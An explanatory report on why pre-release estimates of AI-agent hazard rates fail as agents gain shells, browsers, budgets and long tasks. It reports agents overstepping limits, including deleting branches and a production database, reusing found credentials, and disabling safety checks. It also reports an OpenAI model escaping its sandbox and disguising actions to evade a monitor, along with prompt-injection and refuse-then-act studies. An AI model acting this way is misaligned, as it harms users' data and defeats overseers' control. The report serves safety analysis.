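# Why hazards of AI agents can escape pre-launch estimates when agents gain tools and longer tasks

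## What are developers trying to estimate before an agent is released?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it finishes or someone stops it. Before releasing an agent, its developer needs to estimate roughly how often it will meet situations in which it could do serious harm, and how often it will do that harm when it meets them. The new agent has no record of real use, so the developer relies on substitutes such as logs of the previous model, tests in artificial environments and small trials among staff. But the released agent may work under different conditions from the ones these substitutes reflect. A more capable agent tends to come with new tools and wider permissions, it can work unattended for longer, and customers may give it jobs that nobody gave its predecessor.

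### One assistant in three releases

A developer might sell an accounting assistant to many companies. The first release only answers questions, such as how to book a lease or which tax form a contractor needs. The second adds a web browser and a shell (a program that runs typed commands), so the assistant can download bank statements and reconcile them with the ledger. The third adds a payment card and overnight runs, so a clerk can leave it two hundred supplier invoices in the evening and find them paid in the morning.

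The shell, the browser and the card are tools, meaning ways of acting that the model can call. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's own models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. By that definition, the assistant starts as a chatbot and becomes an agent with its second release.

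A permission is what an agent may do with its tools without asking a person first, and it can vary a great deal while the tools stay the same. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, uses a four-level scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. At the lowest level, a person acts and uses the system as a tool, as when a clerk reads the assistant's answer and books the lease herself. A clerk who approves each payment before it goes out is "in the loop". If the assistant pays by itself while she watches and can step in, she is "on the loop". If it pays overnight with nobody watching, she is "out of the loop". The study does not count an automatic threshold as a person reviewing the case. A software-enforced cap on every payment would limit the damage from an overnight run, but the run would still be out of the loop.

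*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world. They include whatever the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings together let it do, so a banking password saved in the browser counts as well as the browser itself. When a task requires an affordance, the *Playbook* recommends limiting the associated permissions. For example, an agent's payment card might work only for suppliers already on file.

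The last term, task horizon, is the length of task an agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It differs from how long the agent itself runs, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. The company warns against comparing these figures directly, because METR's measures task difficulty and its own measure elapsed time. The accounting assistant might take twenty minutes to reconcile a ledger that would take an accountant two days, or spend a whole night on invoices that are individually trivial.

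### Hazard frequency and harm rate

A hazard is a situation in which an available action could cause serious harm. Suppose the assistant is reconciling accounts and can write to a company's live ledger, where one wrong command could overwrite a year of records. This is a hazard even if the assistant never runs such a command. The hazard frequency is the share of deployed tasks in which the hazard arises, and the harm rate is the share in which the agent takes the harmful action. An agent can have a harm rate of zero either because it avoids the harmful action or because the hazard never arises.

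The harm rate is a sum over situations, where a situation is a kind of task together with a set of permissions:

harm rate = Σ P(task) × P(permissions | task) × P(harmful action | task, permissions)

P(task) is how often customers give the agent that kind of task. P(permissions | task) is how often they grant those permissions along with it; the bar means "given", and it is there because a company may let the assistant download statements freely and still insist on approving its ledger entries. P(harmful action | task, permissions) is the chance that the agent takes the harmful action at some point in its trajectory, the full sequence of its actions and observations in one task. Leaving out the chance of the harmful action, and adding up only the situations in which that action is available, gives the hazard frequency. (On long tasks this split is less clean, since the agent's own earlier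 steps help decide whether a hazard arises at all.)

A release can change all three factors at once. The figures below are invented. They assume that a clerk catches every bad command sent to her for approval, so only unsupervised writes to the ledger count.

| | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that involve the live ledger | 2% | 10% |
| Share of those in which the agent may write without asking | 10% | 50% |
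| Chance that it then corrupts the records | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Hazard frequency, per million tasks | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Harm rate, per million tasks | 2 | 25 |

The newer agent is half as likely to go wrong in any one hazard, but it damages ledgers more than twelve times as often because companies give it five times as much ledger work and waive approval for that work five times as often. At a million tasks a day, the number of corrupted ledgers would rise from two a day to twenty-five. A test on a fixed set of ledger tasks would have correctly recorded an improvement in the agent's behaviour.

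Much of this is outside the developer's control. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly produce the autonomy that agents exercise in practice, so evaluations before deployment cannot fully characterise it. In the accounting example, customers choose the tasks, customers and default settings together determine the permissions, and the model determines only which actions to take.

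### Why the number matters

Developers want these estimates mainly to decide whether to release an agent. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires providers of the most advanced models to assess the probability and severity of each systemic risk and compare the result with acceptance criteria they set in advance. The Code, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists affordances, including the degree of human oversight, among the sources of risk. It also requires risk tiers to be based on model capabilities, which is a slight drawback because a capability score doesn't measure how many customers will let the agent act freely on their financial records.

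The estimates also matter in training, because a developer who trains an agent on rare dangerous cases has to decide how much weight to give those cases relative to everyday work. The right weight depends partly on how often the dangerous cases will come up.

Ordinary safety evaluations are a poor way to estimate how often a model will misbehave after release. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to three weaknesses. Test suites may miss many of the uses that could lead a new model to misbehave. They also rely on prompts written or chosen because they were likely to make a model fail, so the mix doesn't represent real use. And models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. A model that fails on 30% of hand-picked hard cases might therefore fail on almost any share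 of real ones. The researchers still recommend keeping such tests for stress-testing and for rare, severe failures.

### What developers use instead of a deployment record

Any source that stands in for real deployment before launch is a proxy. Six are common enough to list.

| Proxy | What the developer observes |
|---|---|
| Previous model's traffic | Real tasks, with the permissions customers gave the old model |
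| Sandbox tests | The new agent's actions in an isolated environment that the developer built |
| Red teams | Failures that people can provoke when they try to |
| Internal pilots | The new agent doing real work for the developer's own staff |
| Human analogues | Errors and abuses by people who hold similar access |
| Expert judgement | Informed opinion, including on situations that have no record |

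These proxies help estimate different parts of the sum. Old traffic is the best record of what customers ask for, and Williams and colleagues use it in a method they call deployment simulation. They take the opening of a real conversation with the previous model, let the unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often the reply is bad. This measures the new model's behaviour on the old model's tasks. The method gave informative forecasts across several GPT-5-series releases, but they caution that the results are not evidence that it is robust to sudden, large changes in the tools and actions available to a model. If the developer knows how the task mix will change, it can correct for the change with importance weights, which count a logged situation more heavily when it will be more common after launch. This correction can't cover the accounting assistant's ledger commands, because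 its first release left no logs of them to reweight.

A sandbox can supply those commands. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents. The agent picks its own tool calls, but tools that would normally read or change live records return synthetic answers in the correct format. A batch of 100 trajectories takes under ten minutes, and the screen has caught failed tool calls before they affected any customers. By design, the method does not test what happens inside the tools. A test of this kind would show which command the accounting assistant sends to the ledger, but not what the command does to a real company's records or how many companies will allow it.

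Internal pilots come closer to real conditions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and that it paused access as a result. But an AI laboratory's staff do different work from accounts clerks, so a pilot is better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often customers will see it.

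Human analogues and expert judgement are probably the weakest of the six for predicting how the agent itself will act, but they are available before the agent exists. A developer can ask how often clerks with a company card pay forged invoices, or ask fraud investigators what they would expect. CSET notes that the EU Code has providers draw on incident databases and interviews with experts and laypeople, alongside model evaluations.

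### Ordinary drift and shift that the release causes

The mix of tasks would change even if the developer released nothing. Companies close their books at the end of the year, a change in tax law brings two weeks of questions, and new customers use the product differently from old ones. Anthropic reports, for example, that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Its suggested explanations include a doubling of the user base and the end of the holidays, when people may have returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

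In a capability-induced shift, by contrast, the agent's own new abilities change the situations it meets. Few people ask a chatbot to pay two hundred invoices, but once the assistant can pay them, users will send it invoices, and some of them will be forged. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) made a similar distinction for learning algorithms in general in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their example of a shift that would happen anyway is a crash-prediction system that learned from summer data and then meets snowy roads. A system that warns drivers of collisions, however, changes its own data whenever a driver heeds the warning. They also distinguish a change in who the users are from a change in what a given user wants. An agent release can cause both, as new kinds of company sign up and existing customers bring new work.

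The theory of performative prediction formalizes this. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Standard machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of data. The paper replaces it with a distribution map, D(θ), which assigns to each model θ the data that would result from deploying it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the standard version of the theory allows deployment to change the inputs as well as the outcomes. That version is the one to use for agents, because their inputs include their tasks.

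Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the risk of a new model θ that replaces a current model φ into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The equation is true by definition, as they say, but it shows where the forecast goes wrong. Let risk be the harm rate, φ the assistant's second release and θ its third. On the old mix of tasks and permissions, the third release would meet 2,000 hazards per million tasks and mishandle 1 in every 2,000, so Risk(θ, D(φ)) is 1 per million. The true figure is 25 per million, and the bracketed term is the difference of 24. Even a developer who replayed the old traffic perfectly would forecast that the harm rate would halve.

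The size of the bracket in practice depends on how smoothly the data change with the model. Perdomo and colleagues assume that similar models lead to similar data, and they can guarantee little without an assumption of this kind. The assumption seems reasonable for a modest update to a chatbot. It fits agents less well because the theory defines similarity by the models' parameters, and a developer can attach a payment card without changing any parameters and get a very different set of tasks. To cover agents, θ would have to include tools and permissions as well as the model's parameters.

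The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, but real use is less consistent. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted work time in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and that it rose smoothly across model releases. The company argues that if capability alone had driven the increase, there would have been a jump at each launch. Growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements probably explain part of it. So some changes in what agents do are gradual enough for a developer to follow as they happen.

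Williams and colleagues compared rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over time. In the median category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, but in the categories that varied most, it varied more between models. Changes to system prompts in mid-deployment confound the comparison, and the rates reflect changes in how the models were used as well as in the models themselves. Still, the results suggest that drift during deployment could be the bigger problem for a developer in most categories, while a new release could bring larger surprises in the few that vary most.

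Daniel Dewey's forum post *My understanding of the alignment problem* defines a related idea from AI alignment, high-level distribution shift, as a change in the broader situation that leaves the basic workings of the domain intact. The model stays competent, but its behaviour may depart from what its makers intended. One of his examples is a model that commits fraud once it can get away with it. In the accounting case, ledgers and bank statements look the same at night as in the afternoon, but no clerk is watching at night. The chance of a harmful action may then differ from the chance the developer measured under supervision.

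A commenter on Dewey's post objected that everything in the real world constantly undergoes distributional shift, so the concept doesn't narrow anything down, and that the danger comes from how a model thinks rather than where it operates. Dewey answered that a model that misbehaves in the wild will usually either have misbehaved unnoticed in training or have met a situation too unlike its training. The objection has some force against distributional shift as an explanation of why a model is dangerous, but less against using the concept to forecast which situations a particular release will make more common. The list of tools the release adds already narrows those situations down considerably.

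## What can go wrong with a shell, a browser or a budget that cannot go wrong in chat?

A chatbot can do harm only through someone who acts on its answer. If the first release of the accounting assistant recommends a command that would wipe the ledger, a clerk still has to log in and run it, and she may notice the problem first. The second release can run the command itself. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) divides an agentic system into a model, an environment and a harness. The environment is whatever the agent's actions can change, such as files, databases and websites. The harness is the software between the two, which determines which actions the model can request and carries them out. In a chat evaluation, nothing the model writes changes the environment. Each tool added to the harness gives the model access to another part of the environment.

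### A shell

An agent with a shell can reach anything that typed commands can reach from its machine, which often includes shared source code, servers and cloud accounts. It can also use any password or access key left on the disk.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are shared copies of code that people may still be working on. Another uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a live production database.

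Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happens to find. Anthropic distinguishes this from an honest mistake about the "blast radius", or how much an action will affect. An agent might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. The distinction matters for test design because a test for overeagerness needs an obstacle and an unauthorised way around it, while a test for misjudged scope needs resources that look more private or disposable than they are.

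The requests that led to trouble were ordinary. In examples that Anthropic adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete remote branches when the user may have meant only those on the local machine. Another user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to a colleague. One agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens. Another failed a safety check during a deployment and tried again with the check switched off. A chatbot given the same requests would have explained how to delete a branch or cancel a job.

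More recent incidents follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that an automatic check blocked inside the company. One agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An agent asked to set up read-only access to billing picked a role with full administrative control.

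The automatic check is a second model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic found that it let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) probably hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. The same command can be harmful or routine depending on what the user meant, so dangerous commands are hard to count even with complete logs.

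Both the customer and the hosting provider have given accounts of one accident outside the laboratories. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, reported that a coding agent had deleted his company's production database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, which quotes Crane at length, the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, his hosting provider, using a token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he did not know that it could also delete volumes.

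Railway confirms most of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes on the company's behalf that the token had the broadest access Railway offers and that the agent used it to call the delete function directly. Crane said that the agent's command also deleted the backups, but Abdelwahab says that they only appeared unavailable in Railway's interface and that the company keeps further copies offsite. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed, two days after the incident, that the data were back.

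PocketOS seems to have suffered from both of Anthropic's failure types. The agent was overeager, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. When Crane questioned it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the company's test environment. If so, it also mistook the scope of the deletion. The command alone shows the overreach, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted.

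Whether anyone could undo the damage depended more on Railway than on the agent. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab says that Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. The same mistake by the same model would now do much less harm, but no test of the model would show the improvement. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian trade-press report, describes another case, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and backups restored only part of the data.

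Chat logs contain plenty of text about deleting databases, including the exact commands, but they don't contain the forgotten token, because a chatbot has no disk to search. The token is also a problem for the sum in the previous section, which treats permissions as something customers grant. Crane would have said that his agent could manage domains at most, so a developer who surveyed customers about the permissions they intended to give would have missed the hazard.

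### A browser

A browser gives the agent access to websites and to any accounts the user has logged in to. It also exposes the agent to text written by strangers, some of whom may want to take control of it.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, to make the agent follow them instead of the user's request. The accounting assistant might open a supplier's invoice page that contains a line, too pale for a person to see, telling it to send last month's bank statements to an outside address. The model receives the page as text alongside the clerk's instructions, and the attack works if it treats the line as an instruction too. If a user pasted the same page into a chatbot without tools, the chatbot could only write a bad answer. An agent with a browser can send the statements. That disclosure can't be undone,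 whereas the owner of a stolen password can limit the lasting damage by noticing the theft and changing the password in time.

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company commissioned by Anthropic, measured how often such attacks succeed. Anthropic published the results in its post on auto mode. The testers wrote 72 injection scenarios, which they kept from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times against coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Outside a test, a successful attack would have led to an irreversible action such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for credentials.

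| Agent and model | Permission mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode (automatic check on actions) | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models, on average | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

With the permission mode set to automatic review, about 42 of 720 attack attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 137 without it. Almost no attacks on the Claude models were left for the review to catch. Results also differed between tasks where tools returned text and tasks where the agent worked from browser screenshots. Anthropic says that OpenAI's models had higher attack success rates on the browser tasks.

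The winner paid for this comparison, and it has other limitations. Trajectory Labs built its own simple browser connection for both agents, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Shortly before Anthropic published, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the result. The testers also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tuned them against the model in use would probably do better. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with up to about 4% of attacks working.

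Results for an earlier model suggest that the way an agent sees and uses a computer can matter as much as which model it runs. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card (safety document) for Claude Opus 4.6 that one attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. (If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some targets must have been much harder than others.) A developer who tested this attack only in the coding environment would have missed the risk in the graphical interface.

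Some developers publish too little for outsiders to make this kind of comparison. In a review of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing), OpenAI for one and Google for none.

Old chat traffic, however large the sample, is of little help in estimating the risk of prompt injection. Attackers have little to gain from hiding payment instructions in a web page until the assistants that read it can make payments. Giving an agent a browser therefore changes other people's behavior as well as the agent's abilities, and some of the pages that will matter most don't exist before the release.

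### A budget

An agent that can spend money can change what its owner owns and owes. With a payment cap, the direct loss is easier to bound than the damage from a shell command, which depends on what is connected. But an agent can also place orders, sign up for services or offer someone a job, and those commitments can cost more than the balance on the card. A shop might take back unopened goods, and a bank can reverse some card payments, but money transferred to a fraudster often cannot be recovered.

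Much of the research on agents with money has them run shops. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, a model runs a simulated vending machine. Each step is simple, yet performance often deteriorated over long runs, a problem that has more to do with the length of the run than with handling money. Several larger simulations have followed. *AutoVend* (2026), one of the newest, lists a version of the vending benchmark that covers a simulated year, another in which agents compete, and benchmarks for a supermarket, a cross-border shop and a group of online stores that share a warehouse.

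These simulations measure business sense better than hazards. Seller-side benchmarks mainly score an agent by its accumulated economic outcome, and *AutoVend* notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent could pay a forged invoice and still finish the year in profit. Some newer benchmarks trace gains and losses to particular actions, which would be more useful for estimating how often an agent makes a costly payment.

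Andon Labs, the company behind the later vending benchmarks, has also given agents real businesses to run, starting with a vending machine in Anthropic's office (Project Vend) and moving on to shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. People do the physical work, but Andon's premise is that they make none of the decisions.

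The errors reported so far have cost little. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) relays Andon's account of an agent called Mona that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, it also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. In both cases the agent pursued a sensible goal without understanding the kitchen or the food well enough.

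Customers can also exploit an agent that controls money. Before opening its San Francisco shop, Andon worked with Anthropic on a vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where an agent ordered stock and set prices. Reporters quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Journalists who know they are dealing with an experiment are presumably keener to break it than ordinary customers, so the episode is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

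None of these accounts includes a loss per thousand purchases, and people probably retell the purchases because they are funny. The accounts are still useful for listing hazards. Chat logs would have been a poor guide to these hazards, even though they contain plenty of questions about pricing and stock. A chatbot's advice to buy 120 eggs would have gone to someone who knew there was no stove and could have ignored it, and people don't haggle with a chatbot that has nothing to sell.

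### Does good conduct in chat carry over to tools?

A developer who accepts all of this could still hope to use years of chat evaluations to estimate the last factor in the sum, the chance of a harmful action given the task and the permissions. A model that refuses in conversation to help someone misuse patient records might also refuse to fetch the records when it has a tool to do so.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Each field had seven scenarios in which a user sought restricted data. Five used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and two were plain requests. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. One version was neutral, one told the model to check that each action was authorised,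 and one told it to call tools proactively. They also varied whether the request named the tool and whether software monitored or blocked forbidden calls. Including repetitions and some legitimate requests as controls, the study produced 17,420 usable runs.

The researchers scored words and actions separately. They counted a run as safe in text if the model's final reply contained a refusal and none of the personal data they had planted, and as safe in action if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. The "GAP" in the title refers to runs in which the model refused in text but also attempted a forbidden call. The table gives the share of runs in which each model attempted no forbidden call.

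| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Every model sometimes refused in its reply but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times even with the safety prompt, almost half of them in the legal scenarios. GPT-5.2 had the worst result with the tool-encouraging prompt, when 211 of its 266 refusals (79.3%) accompanied a forbidden call. In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply but included the real values in the tool call.

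The published rates allow a rough test of how well a model's refusal predicts its actions. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where it refused and, by subtraction, in about 87% of the others, so its refusals barely predicted its actions. Claude attempted one in 7% of the runs where it refused and in roughly half of the others, so its refusals predicted its actions fairly well. Whether chat behaviour carries over to tool use seems to depend heavily on the model.

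Some of the mismatches may be less serious than they sound. The tools ran before the final reply, so a model could look up data and then decline to pass it on because of what it contained. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, but count the lookup as a violation because a real query would already have reached the database. That is reasonable for a deletion or a payment, but a model that looks up a record and withholds it has done less harm than one that hands it over. The tools were also simulations that returned data without the logins and permission checks of a real system.

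Cartagena and Teixeira are more sceptical about Claude's good score than their evidence warrants. They conclude that Claude mainly avoided tools, rather than following the rules better, because it made no tool calls in 74% of neutral runs, and in runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. But in most of these scenarios any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so a proper refusal would also involve no call, and looking only at runs with a call removes most of the successful refusals. Tool avoidance is a better explanation for DeepSeek, whose score rose from 21% to 50% when the prompt encouraged tool use, apparently because it made about half as many calls of every kind.

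To explain the mismatches, the researchers hypothesize that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the words. Their results give this mixed support. The safety prompt, which is only text, raised the share of runs without a forbidden call by between 15 and 42 percentage points for all six models, so written instructions do affect tool calls. Blocking software, by contrast, reduced leaks of personal data but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. A developer who counted only completed leaks could therefore conclude that a model was behaving safely when the software was blocking its forbidden calls.

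In one of its failures, Claude relied on such a filter. It recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it and decided not to help, then requested four production passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the tools' access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. The controls did stop it in that run, but at PocketOS, Railway's interface accepted the agent's token and deleted the volume.

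Other studies give more reason to doubt that safe behavior in chat carries over to tool use. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study by Kumar and colleagues in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model, pursued 98 of 100 harmful requests that the model had refused in chat. Bisconti and colleagues checked whether an office agent had left a file in an unsafe state after a series of requests that began harmlessly, regardless of what the agent replied. Across nine models, this happened in 44.4% of the cases they judged, and individual models ranged from 20.5% to 92.9%. The rate also depended on the harness. GPT-5.3's rate was only 3.8% in one version of Codex, but it also did less of the legitimate work there, and doing less is an easy way for an agent to avoid unsafe outcomes.

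The Trajectory Labs results are the best evidence for optimism. Anthropic's newest models resisted nearly every attack even without permission checks, which shows that a model can behave well with tools. That behavior may not have come from chat training, though, since a developer can also train a model against injections in tool results. Chat refusals seem to be useful evidence about how some models will treat malicious requests when they have tools, but a developer has to test a model with tools to find out whether this is true of that model.

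Even a perfect record of refusals would be of limited use against accidents, because they often follow from requests that an agent has no reason to refuse. Nobody asked the PocketOS agent for anything objectionable. Cartagena and Teixeira found a milder case among their control requests, which were legitimate but still triggered the rules against forbidden calls 3.8% of the time. When asked to verify a single logging setting, DeepSeek retrieved the value and then made another call that fetched the entire configuration, including secrets. A chatbot with the same habits could not have fetched the extra data.

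## What changes when an agent works for hours instead of minutes?

Suppose the accounting assistant takes 20 actions to reconcile a bank statement and 2,000 to work through a night of invoices. Even if it behaves equally well at every step, the night carries more risk, because there are more steps at which something can go wrong. If each action has the same small probability p of causing harm, and the actions are independent of one another, the probability that a run of n actions causes any harm is

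1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that none of the n actions causes harm. If p is 1 in 10,000, a run of 20 actions has a 0.2% chance of causing harm, a run of 2,000 has about an 18% chance, and a run of roughly 6,900 has a 50% chance.

Most real runs are probably short, as the 45-second median in Claude Code suggests, but a few long ones can account for much of the harm. If 99% of the assistant's runs take 20 actions and 1% take 2,000, about 0.38% of all runs cause harm, and almost half of these harmful runs are long. A developer who looked only at the typical run would forecast 0.2%. To forecast more accurately, the developer needs to know how run lengths will vary after launch, which depends partly on customers.

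Comparing one short run with one long run also makes the long run look worse than it is. A hundred reconciliations of 20 actions each also total 2,000 actions, with the same 18% chance of at least one accident. Under these assumptions, a long run is riskier per task but not per action. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting both how often runs contain any violation and where in the run violations occur. It also suggests recording the number of steps before the first violation, to distinguish agents that fail immediately from those that fail after behaving well for a long time.

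### Why the actions are not independent

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same arithmetic to ordinary mistakes. They assume that a model is equally accurate at every step, that its errors are independent, and that it never corrects itself. They offer this only as a simple starting point, and their experiments show accuracy falling as a task goes on. When the arithmetic is applied to harm, these assumptions can make the estimate too high or too low.

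Obstacles can raise the risk. An agent that gives up after a refused login has little opportunity to do anything it shouldn't. If it instead tries a hundred workarounds, and each has a 1% chance of violating a limit the user cares about, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A value of p measured on runs without obstacles therefore gives little information about the risk on runs with them.

Self-correction lowers the risk. An agent that posts an invoice to the wrong account might notice two hours later, when the totals don't match, and reverse the entry before anyone relies on it. This works only for reversible mistakes, so it would do little for a payment to a fraudster.

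The risk may also be concentrated in a few runs. Suppose that 99 runs in 100 are safe and that in the remaining one, each action has a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm, perhaps because the customer left a password with broad access on the disk. The average risk per action is still 1 in 10,000, and runs of 20 actions would cause harm 0.18% of the time, almost the same as before. But only about 1% of the 2,000-action runs would cause harm, instead of 18%, and each of those runs would contain about 20 harmful actions. A developer could hardly tell these two cases apart with short tests unless they repeated the tests many times in the same setup.

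Researchers studying whether risk rises or falls during a run have mostly looked at task failure, which is easier to measure than harm. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The agent's 50% task horizon would then be a half-life, and the task length it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long. Ord has since withdrawn this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the failure rate appears to fall as a task continues. If harm followed the same pattern, the formula above would overstate the risk of long runs.

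*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works, because they mix changes within a task with differences between tasks. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance, then about 26% of runs fail in the first hour, 17% of the remaining runs fail in the second, and 11% of those still going fail in the third. The failure rate falls because most runs of hard tasks end early, even though no task gets easier. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations.

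### OpenAI's long-running model

An internal OpenAI model is a clear example of persistence creating hazards. The company designed it to work on its own for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI paused the model in 2026 after limited use by staff revealed failures that evaluations had missed.

One failure occurred during a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for submissions to a public code repository. The agent followed the benchmark's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after about an hour the agent found a weakness and published its results. Earlier models had been less persistent and gave up on that part of the task.

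OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, so closing it did not undo the disclosure.

Logs of the earlier models would have been misleading because they would have shown agents reaching a restriction, stopping and returning to the user, which looks like good behaviour. The sandbox may have had the same weakness then, but those models didn't persist long enough to find it. A more persistent model can therefore make an existing weakness hazardous without any new tools or permissions.

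In another case, the model saw that other systems had submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on. The solutions were private, but the model tried to retrieve them. When an automatic check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check, and stated this purpose in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that monitoring individual actions was no longer enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

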